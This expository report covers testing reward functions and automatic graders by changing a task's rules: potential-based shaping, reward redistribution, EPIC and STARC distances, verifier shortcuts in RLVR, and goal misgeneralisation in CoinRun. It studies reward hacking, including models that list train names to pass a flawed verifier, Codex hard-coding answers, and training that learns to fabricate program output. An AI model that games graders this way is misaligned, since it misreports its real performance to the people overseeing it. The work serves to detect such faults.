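Adding the same number to every reward can change the best behaviour. In the maze, adding 2 points per step makes each step earn 1 point instead of costing 1, so the best policy is never to leave. The addition doesn't change the best behaviour if the agent can't affect how long a run lasts, because every policy then gains the same amount.

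### Why a bonus for progress can pay an agent to go in circles

An agent that earns points only at the goal may take a long time to find it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step along the row costs 1 point, and the final step into the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each step forward along the row. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. An agent that does this 100 times before finishing gets 100 points more than one that goes straight to the goal.

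In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20–50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy in the row of positions is to charge 3 points for each step back. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions. For a step from s to s′, the designer adds

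F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, or "telescope". After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, and if γ is below 1, the other term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

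When runs can end, the states where they end must have a potential of zero, or the agent can gain by choosing one ending over another. If a time limit stops a run partway, the leftover term also rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state at that moment.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer assumes more about the environment. The flawed bonus for stepping forward shows how such an assumption can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent is two steps from the goal. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and going to the goal is worth about 101, so the bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 points and going to the goal about 102, so a designer who tried only the lower value would have missed the flaw.

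Potential shaping preserves the best policy, but a training algorithm may not find that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of what its actions are worth. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that how much shaping speeds up learning depends on these initial estimates and on the original rewards. If a tester retrains an agent with a shaped reward and gets a worse policy, the cause is probably the training rather than the reward.

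### Two rewards that agree only while the odds stay the same

A designer can also change the reward for each outcome of an action without changing the best choice, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose an agent chooses between actions L and R. Action L leads to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each, and R always gives a reward of 0.6. One reward function gives 1 in both A and B, while another gives 2 in A and 0 in B. L's average reward is 1 under both functions, so L is the better choice under both.

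Now suppose the probability of A falls to 0.1:

| Reward | Value of L at first | Value of L after the change | Value of R | Best action after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 | 0.6 | L |
| Reward 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.6 | R |

The two rewards were equivalent only because A and B were equally likely. Anyone who replaced one with the other made a hidden assumption about the odds. A small change in the odds would not have exposed this assumption, because reward 2 favours L as long as the probability of A is above 0.3.

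Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It can move reward among the possible next states in any way that keeps the expected reward of each action the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where a is the action and S′ is the next state, drawn with the environment's own probabilities.

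They also proved that such a change can do unlimited harm once the odds shift. For example, a reward of 14.75 in A and −12.75 in B still makes L worth exactly 1 at even odds, but when the probability of A falls to 0.1, L is worth −10. Other pairs with the same average could give L any value at the new odds, so good results at even odds don't limit how badly the reward could mislead the agent at other odds. The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for choosing L regardless of what follows, there is nothing to redistribute between A and B.

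Redistribution also allows any reward for an event that can't happen. In the maze, the reward for stepping through a wall could be a million points without affecting any policy. If a tester then opens a gap in that wall, the maze is no harder to solve, but the best policy may now be to walk back and forth through the gap.

Potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution are the only changes that keep all policies in the same order in a given environment. More changes are possible if only the best policy has to stay the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares two rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best policy, which runs along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to take the top row, which carries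 a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4.

Each condition suggests a rule for the tester to change:

| Change to the reward | When the best policy stays the same | How to test the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Always | No test needed |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Runs last forever with γ below 1, or end only where Φ is 0 | Add a time limit |
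| Add a constant to every step | The agent can't affect how long a run lasts | Let the agent finish early |
| Redistribute among next states | The odds of each next state stay the same | Change the odds |
| Raise the penalty for a mistake the best policy never makes | The best policy still never risks that mistake | Make the agent slip sometimes |

### A procedure for testing a reward

These results suggest a four-step test:

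1. List the rules that the designer took for granted, such as the odds of each outcome, the positions of objects and the length of a run.
2. Change one of them and keep the reward function as it is.
3. Find the best policy under the new rule, by calculation if the environment is small enough and by retraining if not.
4. Compare the resulting behaviour with what the designer would want under the new rule.

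Calculating the best behaviour is preferable to retraining an agent because it rules out poor training as the cause of a bad result. If the tester has to retrain, training several agents under the original rules first helps show how much their behaviour varies by chance.

One useful change is to take away the best option. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states. The reward ranks the user's favourite first but swaps the other two. While the favourite is available, the agent goes there and the reward looks perfect. If the favourite becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the state the user likes least.

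### How thirty experts fared with a simple task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible. The experts' reward functions gave a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

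The program moved the food and water each time an expert trained a new agent, and the experts had to write a reward that worked wherever they were placed. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each final reward and checked whether it did the task as well as any policy could. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners.

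One of the failing rewards gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent could collect 0.5 points on most steps by standing at the water and drinking. Going to eat could earn 1 point per step, but the agent would eventually get thirsty and have to walk back both hungry and thirsty. The trip was worthwhile only when the food was near. The reward therefore had a hidden assumption about distance, which moving the food exposed.

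Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each condition was, and few considered how the points would add up over many steps. Potential shaping also starts with a judgement of how good each state is, but it gives a bonus only for changes in that judgement. An agent that stays in a fairly good state gets no bonus, whereas under many of the experts' reward functions it received points again at every step.

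The experts did not need to add such bonuses, because all the available algorithms could learn from a reward given only for not being hungry. Yet 97% of the experts added something else. They tried about four rewards each during an hour-long session. Such trial and error seems to be common, since 22 of 24 practitioners in a separate survey had used it for their latest reward.

Designing a reward by trial and error can also fit it to the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and chosen one that worked at least in the easiest layout. They retrained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), a reward the expert had rejected did clearly better than the chosen one with at least one algorithm. The threshold was fairly low, a lead of 4 non-hungry steps per 200-step run, but some of the differences were large.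 With one algorithm, agents trained on one expert's final reward averaged 0.2 non-hungry steps per run, compared with 28 for a reward the expert had tried earlier.

They also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did while learning from them, then changed a training setting and ranked them again. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07. Some of this difference may reflect real changes in the best policy, as in the example of stepping back and forth, because they had removed only rewards with one obvious fault. A smaller comparison avoids much of this problem because it used 107 rewards that had the right best policy in easy layouts. The correlations between algorithms were still only −0.08 to 0.25, so good results with one algorithm are weak evidence that a reward will work with another.

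### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can allow for possible bad assumptions in its reward without waiting for a tester to find them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the environment the designer had in mind. Related methods infer a reward from behaviour instead.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that the real world may contain lava. The stated reward gives no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

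Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they are designing for:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV).

Here V is how well the robot would behave in the design environment if given the stated reward, judged by the intended reward. The number β reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the stated one.

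The design maps have no lava, so V is the same whether the designer intended a large penalty for lava or none. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from the stated reward. To be safe, it considers a range of rewards that fit the evidence and chooses a route that does well even under the worst of them.

In experiments on maps with 5% lava, these cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed about every square in the design maps but disagreed about lava, which one sensor registered as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The program sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots, and the sorting made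 it harder for the cautious robots to work out which other rewards fitted the evidence.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will have to ask the designer. Planning for the worst case also breaks an invariance relation. Adding the same amount to every route's value doesn't affect a robot that maximises its average reward, but if the amount differs between possible reward functions, it can change which one looks worst, and therefore which route a robot that plans for the worst case takes. The designer has to choose a reference point, such as the value of staying put, and the best choice may depend on the situation.

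### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Reward-distance measures compare two reward functions directly, so that nobody has to train an agent on each. The measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed, called EPIC, first removes any potential shaping from both rewards. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what is left over many possible steps and converts it to a distance:

√((1 − ρ)/2).

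EPIC gives a distance of 0 to two rewards that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, and a distance of 1 to two opposite rewards. It gives Path and Cliff a distance of 0.27, even though they have the same best policy when the agent never slips.

EPIC can detect a bad learned reward even when the policy trained alongside it performs well. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn a reward for steering around a wall to a goal. One method trained a policy and a reward together, and the policy scored −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But the learned reward was far from the true one, with an EPIC distance of about 0.8. A policy trained from scratch on that learned reward scored −30.7, and −29.0 when they moved the wall. Two other learned rewards had distances of 0.1 or less and produced good policies with the wall in either position.

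The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps the tester samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" that matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When they sampled steps from an expert's routes, which almost never passed that spot, the distance between the two rewards was practically zero. When they mixed expert and random moves, it rose to about 0.4.

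EPIC ignores the environment's transition rules, so it gives rewards 1 and 2 from the worked example the same distance whatever the odds are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of measures that account for those rules by also removing the effects of redistribution. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. Rewards 1 and 2 therefore have a distance of zero at even odds and a positive distance once the probability of A falls to 0.1. A tester can calculate the distance under the old and new rules to see whether a rule change makes two rewards rank policies differently.

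The STARC distance between two rewards also bounds how much an agent can lose by following one when the other is correct. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, and EPIC at 0.78. Estimates of the distance from samples can be far off. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.9 when it should have been 0, although the measure still ranked four rewards in the expected order by their distance from the true one.

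### Someone still has to know the right behaviour

These measures need a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. But methods that learned from the same data may share a hidden assumption.

The four-step procedure has a similar difficulty. In the worked example, the mathematics shows that rewards 1 and 2 have different best actions after the odds change, but not which reward is right. Suppose action L sends a parcel by courier, A means it arrives, B means it gets lost, and R uses a slower van that always delivers. If the courier starts losing 90% of parcels, the agent should switch to the van. Reward 2 is right, and reward 1 is faulty because it also rewards the agent for lost parcels.

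Now suppose L sends a robot to clean one of two equally dirty rooms at random, and R sends it to tidy the hall. The designer doesn't mind which room the robot cleans. If L starts sending it to the second room 90% of the time, L is still the better choice, so reward 1 is right. The numbers are the same in both examples, which differ only in what the designer intended.

Booth and colleagues could count the experts' mistakes because their game had a known true score, but they acknowledge that such a score is often hard to write down. Writing one is easier for tasks where a program can check the answer, provided that the program checks the right thing. Otherwise, a tester can choose changes with an obvious right response, such as moving the food, or show the resulting behaviour to the designer. Booth and colleagues mention a method by He and Dragan that finds environments where a reward leads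 to the wrong behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward. Recognising bad behaviour is often easier than writing a reward that prevents it, but the designer of the dirt-and-grass robot would first have to see a map with lava.

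## Do automatic graders reward the task or an accident of how it is presented?

Many language models now learn from scores given by a program instead of a person. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to the same problem and a verifier checks each one, usually scoring it 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers mostly use RLVR for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a stored solution or run it against tests.

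A verifier is a reward function, so it can contain hidden assumptions like any other. The changes in the previous section altered the reward or the odds, but here the tester usually keeps the verifier fixed and changes the problem or the answer.

### Sorting trains by name

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists some trains, their cars and their directions of travel, and the solver must find the shortest logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car" and a bad one is "train0 goes east".

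The verifier runs each answer as a program rather than comparing it word for word with a stored rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. *SLR* (2025), which introduced the puzzles, defines an answer as correct if it classifies every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. The bad answer meets this definition, so it passes. The hidden assumption in the verifier's design was that any answer that sorts the given trains correctly must be a rule.

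Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names, such as t1 and c1, but the same colours and other attributes. The rule about red cars still implies that t1 goes east, while "train0 goes east" no longer applies to any train. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

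This invariance relation is unusually safe from false alarms. A rule that mentions only attributes works equally well whatever the trains are called. The model also answers only once, so a violation can't come from random differences between two answers. The new names must be fresh, because if the tester only shuffled the old names and happened to swap eastbound trains with one another, a list of names would still pass.

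Some shortcuts were plain lists. GPT-5 mini answered one puzzle by naming ten eastbound trains, from train0 to train9. GPT-5 wrote another list as a rule in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to hide the shortcut. But the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may have been following the requested format.

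Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows results for some of the models at the hardest level. The last column adds the shortcuts to the answers that passed the renamed check, giving the score the ordinary check would have reported.

| Model | RLVR training | Passed the renamed check | Shortcuts out of 250 | Passed the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
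| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Presumed not | 14% | 0 | 14% |
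| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The ordinary check would have ranked GPT-5 nano far above GPT-5, by 77% to 50%. On the renamed puzzles, GPT-5 nano solved 3%.

The results from Helff and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. They based that conclusion on the other models making no shortcuts at any level, but OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B had RLVR training and also made none. GPT-5 mini made none at low effort but 59 on the hardest puzzles at high effort. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts across all models and levels. Helff and colleagues could also only presume which of OpenAI's models had RLVR training. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid programs, so those models had fewer chances to produce a shortcut that worked.

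OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B make a fairer comparison because they had the same training setup, except that OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR. OLMo-3 took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3.1 took 13. This fits the idea that longer training against a flawed verifier encourages shortcuts, though 13 is a small number.

### Changing only the verifier

To test whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles. One copy got its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the renamed check. They scored both copies with both checks, with a maximum score of 10.

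When the ordinary check was the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap between them was about 3.5 points. The gap stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward.

This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because only the verifier differed. But Helff and colleagues ran each version once, on one kind of puzzle, and don't know whether larger models would behave the same way. The near-zero gap means that the second copy didn't rely on names, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because a shortcut that survives renaming would raise both scores equally.

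### Shortcuts that survive renaming

Suppose a puzzle has two eastbound trains, one with a short red car carrying a circle and the other with a long red car carrying two squares. A model could answer that a train goes east if it has a short red car with a circle or a long red car with two squares. This answer contains no names, so it passes both checks as long as no westbound train fits either description. But it still lists the trains one by one, so a puzzle with ten eastbound trains would need ten descriptions.

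Renaming the colours as well would not expose it. If the tester changes "red" to "green" in both the puzzle and the answer, the general rule and the list both survive. If the tester changes only the puzzle, both fail. Three other tests would work:

- **Change an irrelevant detail.** If colour alone decides the direction, replacing the circle with a triangle should make no difference. The rule about red cars still sends the train east, but the list no longer covers it.
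- **Add new trains.** The tester labels some new trains by the same rule. The list misses every eastbound train that doesn't match one of its descriptions.
- **Limit the length.** The puzzle asks for the shortest rule, so the verifier can reject an answer that is much longer than a known solution.

The first two tests require the tester to know the intended rule, and they can raise false alarms. If every red car in a puzzle also has a roof, and no other car does, "has a car with a roof" fits the examples as well as "has a red car". An honest answer that uses the roof rule would fail on a new train whose only red car is roofless and which has no other roofed car. The tester should therefore use only changes and new trains on which all simple rules that fit the examples agree.

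New cases also help only if they differ enough from the old ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid about 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, no solution that merely stored the visible answers passed the hidden tests. But three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the visible and hidden tests came from the same collection and covered too narrow a range of inputs. Four honest attempts also failed a hidden test, raising false alarms.

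The other nine problems had faulty tests. Most of these tests rejected some valid answers, which may leave a shortcut as the only way to pass. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

### Testing a verifier before training

A tester can look for faults in a verifier before any model trains on it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used metamorphic testing in the strict sense to do this for four programs that check mathematical answers. The source case is a correct answer, and the follow-up case is the same answer in a different form, such as ½ with a full stop after it, which the verifier should also accept.

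The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same library, math-verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. In the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics. Xin counted only the forms that each program is supposed to handle, although deciding which forms those are takes some judgement.

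Another of the programs accepted every rewritten answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. It also failed a directional relation, which requires that adding 1 to a correct number turns acceptance into rejection. The program rejected all these wrong answers when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, and

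(10,001 − 10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0001.

The hidden assumption is that such a small relative error must come from rounding. That is reasonable for a measured length but wrong for an exact count.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, which means giving a program many awkward inputs to see which it mishandles. Ray planted realistic faults in three kinds of verifier, then gave wrong answers to each faulty verifier and to a stricter version of it.

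| What the verifier checks | Examples of planted faults | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | Accepts the first number anywhere in the text | 83.2% |
| Tool calls (a model's requests to other programs) | Checks that the required fields exist, but not their contents | 86.9% |
| Short programs | Runs only the visible tests, or accepts the expected text if the program prints it | 55.7% |

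The strict versions accepted none of the wrong answers. Ray designed the answers to trigger the faults, so these rates don't predict how often a real model would benefit from those faults. But such faults can be easy to find. A simple search that tried answers from a fixed pool, with only the rewards as feedback, got the faulty arithmetic verifier to accept a wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

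When the missing checks were added one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic verifier's wrong acceptances from 100 out of 120 to 28. Tightening the numerical tolerance then eliminated the remaining 28.

Ray also tested existing software. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, which Ray's strict verifier required. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the task requires a marked answer too. The jsonschema validator accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them, so the test did not show whether it can reject a readable but wrong call.

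Ray's method gives the same input to two checkers and treats the stricter one as the oracle, so it isn't metamorphic testing in the strict sense. If both checkers make the same mistake, the method misses it. The results of either method also depend on the choice of inputs. The math-verify library wrongly rejected none of Ray's 40 correct answers, but its default setting rejected a fifth of Xin's rewritten ones.

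### Graders that are themselves language models

Developers can't write explicit rules to check whether a reply to a customer is helpful. For such tasks, they often train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score responses, or use a language model as a judge.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of responses, one better than the other, from a standard benchmark. They changed the pairs in 28 ways and checked whether each model still preferred the better response. They compared rankings because even a harmless change can fairly affect a score. Stray quotation marks, for example, might make a response slightly worse, but if both responses have them, the better one should still rank higher.

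In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the right solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the graders' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A held-out test from the same benchmark would not have revealed this. Some other changes reduced accuracy to below chance.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model R to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. For a prompt x and a human score s, the training minimised

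(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

where α sets how much the agreement between the two scores matters. The average loss of accuracy under the 28 changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary conversations and from 20.7 to 15.8 on mathematics and code, although training used only paraphrases of conversations. But accuracy on the unchanged conversations also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions the new model lost less accuracy under the changes than the standard one, but was still less accurate after them. A smaller drop therefore doesn't always mean a better grader. Some of the violations may also be false alarms, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have altered their meaning.

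A judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models with safety rules reworded to keep the same meaning. For three of the models, the rewording changed 3.5–7.6% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when the rules stayed the same, so most of the changes that rewording seemed to cause were due to chance.

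A judge that gives every response the same grade would pass any invariance test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore supplements its changes of layout and wording with a directional test, which rewrites a good response to break the grading rules and checks whether the judge reverses its verdict, as it should.

### Which mistakes training makes worse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built deliberate mistakes into a verifier for sums with decimals and used it to train two small language models. When the verifier rejected some correct answers, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. This was true even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

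Wrong acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word. They still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write what looked like a Python program and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The number of mistakes the verifier made poorly predicted how much they hurt the models' accuracy. In another experiment, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the models' accuracy levelled off early. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

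These results suggest that the full stops in Xin's tests would mostly slow training, because a model can learn to leave them out. The exception is a type of problem on which the verifier rejects every answer, because the model then has no success to learn from.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found that the effect of a verifier's mistake also depends on how many problems share it. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the figure ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and a higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points.

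Because the network uses the same weights for every problem, rewarding a particular wrong answer on one problem tends to make that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it tends to make it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

How widely a grader accepts a wrong answer affects which faults to repair first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Making the grader reject the wrong answer it had accepted on every problem gave a final accuracy of 98.7%, while making it reject the wrong answers it had accepted on only one problem each gave 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

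Listing trains by name works on every puzzle, so on this account training should amplify it, as it did in Helff and colleagues' experiment. But the comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues studied identical wrong answers in a network with about 100,000 parameters, while the lists of trains differ from puzzle to puzzle.

Testing a verifier before training may at least predict what kind of damage it will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out the true reasons exactly. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, so citing extra facts did not lower the score. The model learned to cite seven or eight of the ten available facts. In one run, its score from the flawed verifier ended at 0.94 while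 its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87 on average. A directional relation would have exposed this fault, because adding an irrelevant reason to an explanation should lower its score.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were generally too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted the type of failure but not its size. The same flawed verifier lowered the true score by about 0.22 points in one software setup and by 0.02–0.10 in another. Verifiers that gave inaccurate scores but ranked explanations almost correctly did little harm, which makes sense because this kind of training compares answers within a group.

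Monitoring training can't replace such tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that a training record alone can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. The record contains the problems, the model's answers and the verifier's verdicts, and it would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or half of them were wrong.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a series of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they independently checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% were correct.

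A valid metamorphic relation also adds information from outside the training record. For example, the renaming check uses the fact that a train's name is unrelated to its direction.

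## Can changing the rules reveal what an agent is aiming at?

Even with a sound reward function, an agent can learn to pursue something that always accompanies the reward in training, rather than the reward itself, and still get a perfect score. A tester can find out which it learned by changing the rules so that the two no longer occur together.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of different ones.

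Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, since it gave reward only for reaching the coin. The agents' good results depended on the hidden assumption that the coin is always at the right-hand end.

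Counting coins can make this failure look like partial success, because a moved coin often lies in the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the retrained agent was better at staying alive. Suppose an agent that aims for the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and one that ignores it would get it in 55.5%. A missed coin is then much more informative than a collected one, because a miss favours the explanation that the agent ignores the coin by about 9 to 1, while a collected coin favours the explanation that it aims for the coin by only 1.7 to 1.

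Varying the coin's position during training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test levels, and placing it at random in more training levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

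Other games need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. In both games the layout changed from level to level, but this did not help because the reward stayed in the same place.

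### Candidate aims and the changes that separate them

Running past the coin is evidence that the agent isn't aiming for it, but this behavior fits at least two other aims: reaching the end wall, or going as far right as the path allows. Touching the coin ends the level. The table shows what each aim predicts.

| Change | Aim: the coin | Aim: the right-hand wall | Aim: the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
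| Repaint the background | Runs right, gets the coin | Runs right, gets the coin | Runs right, gets the coin |
| Open the wall, leave the coin beside it | Runs right, gets the coin | Runs right, gets the coin | Runs right, gets the coin |
| Move the coin off the main route | Goes to the coin | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Passes the coin, stops at the wall |
| Move the coin and open the wall | Goes to the coin | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Passes the coin, goes through the wall |

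A change can distinguish these three aims only if they lead to different predictions. Repainting the background can't distinguish them, though it may reveal other hidden assumptions. Opening the wall doesn't help either while the coin lies in front of it, because the agent touches the coin first. Opening the wall and moving the coin together distinguishes all three.

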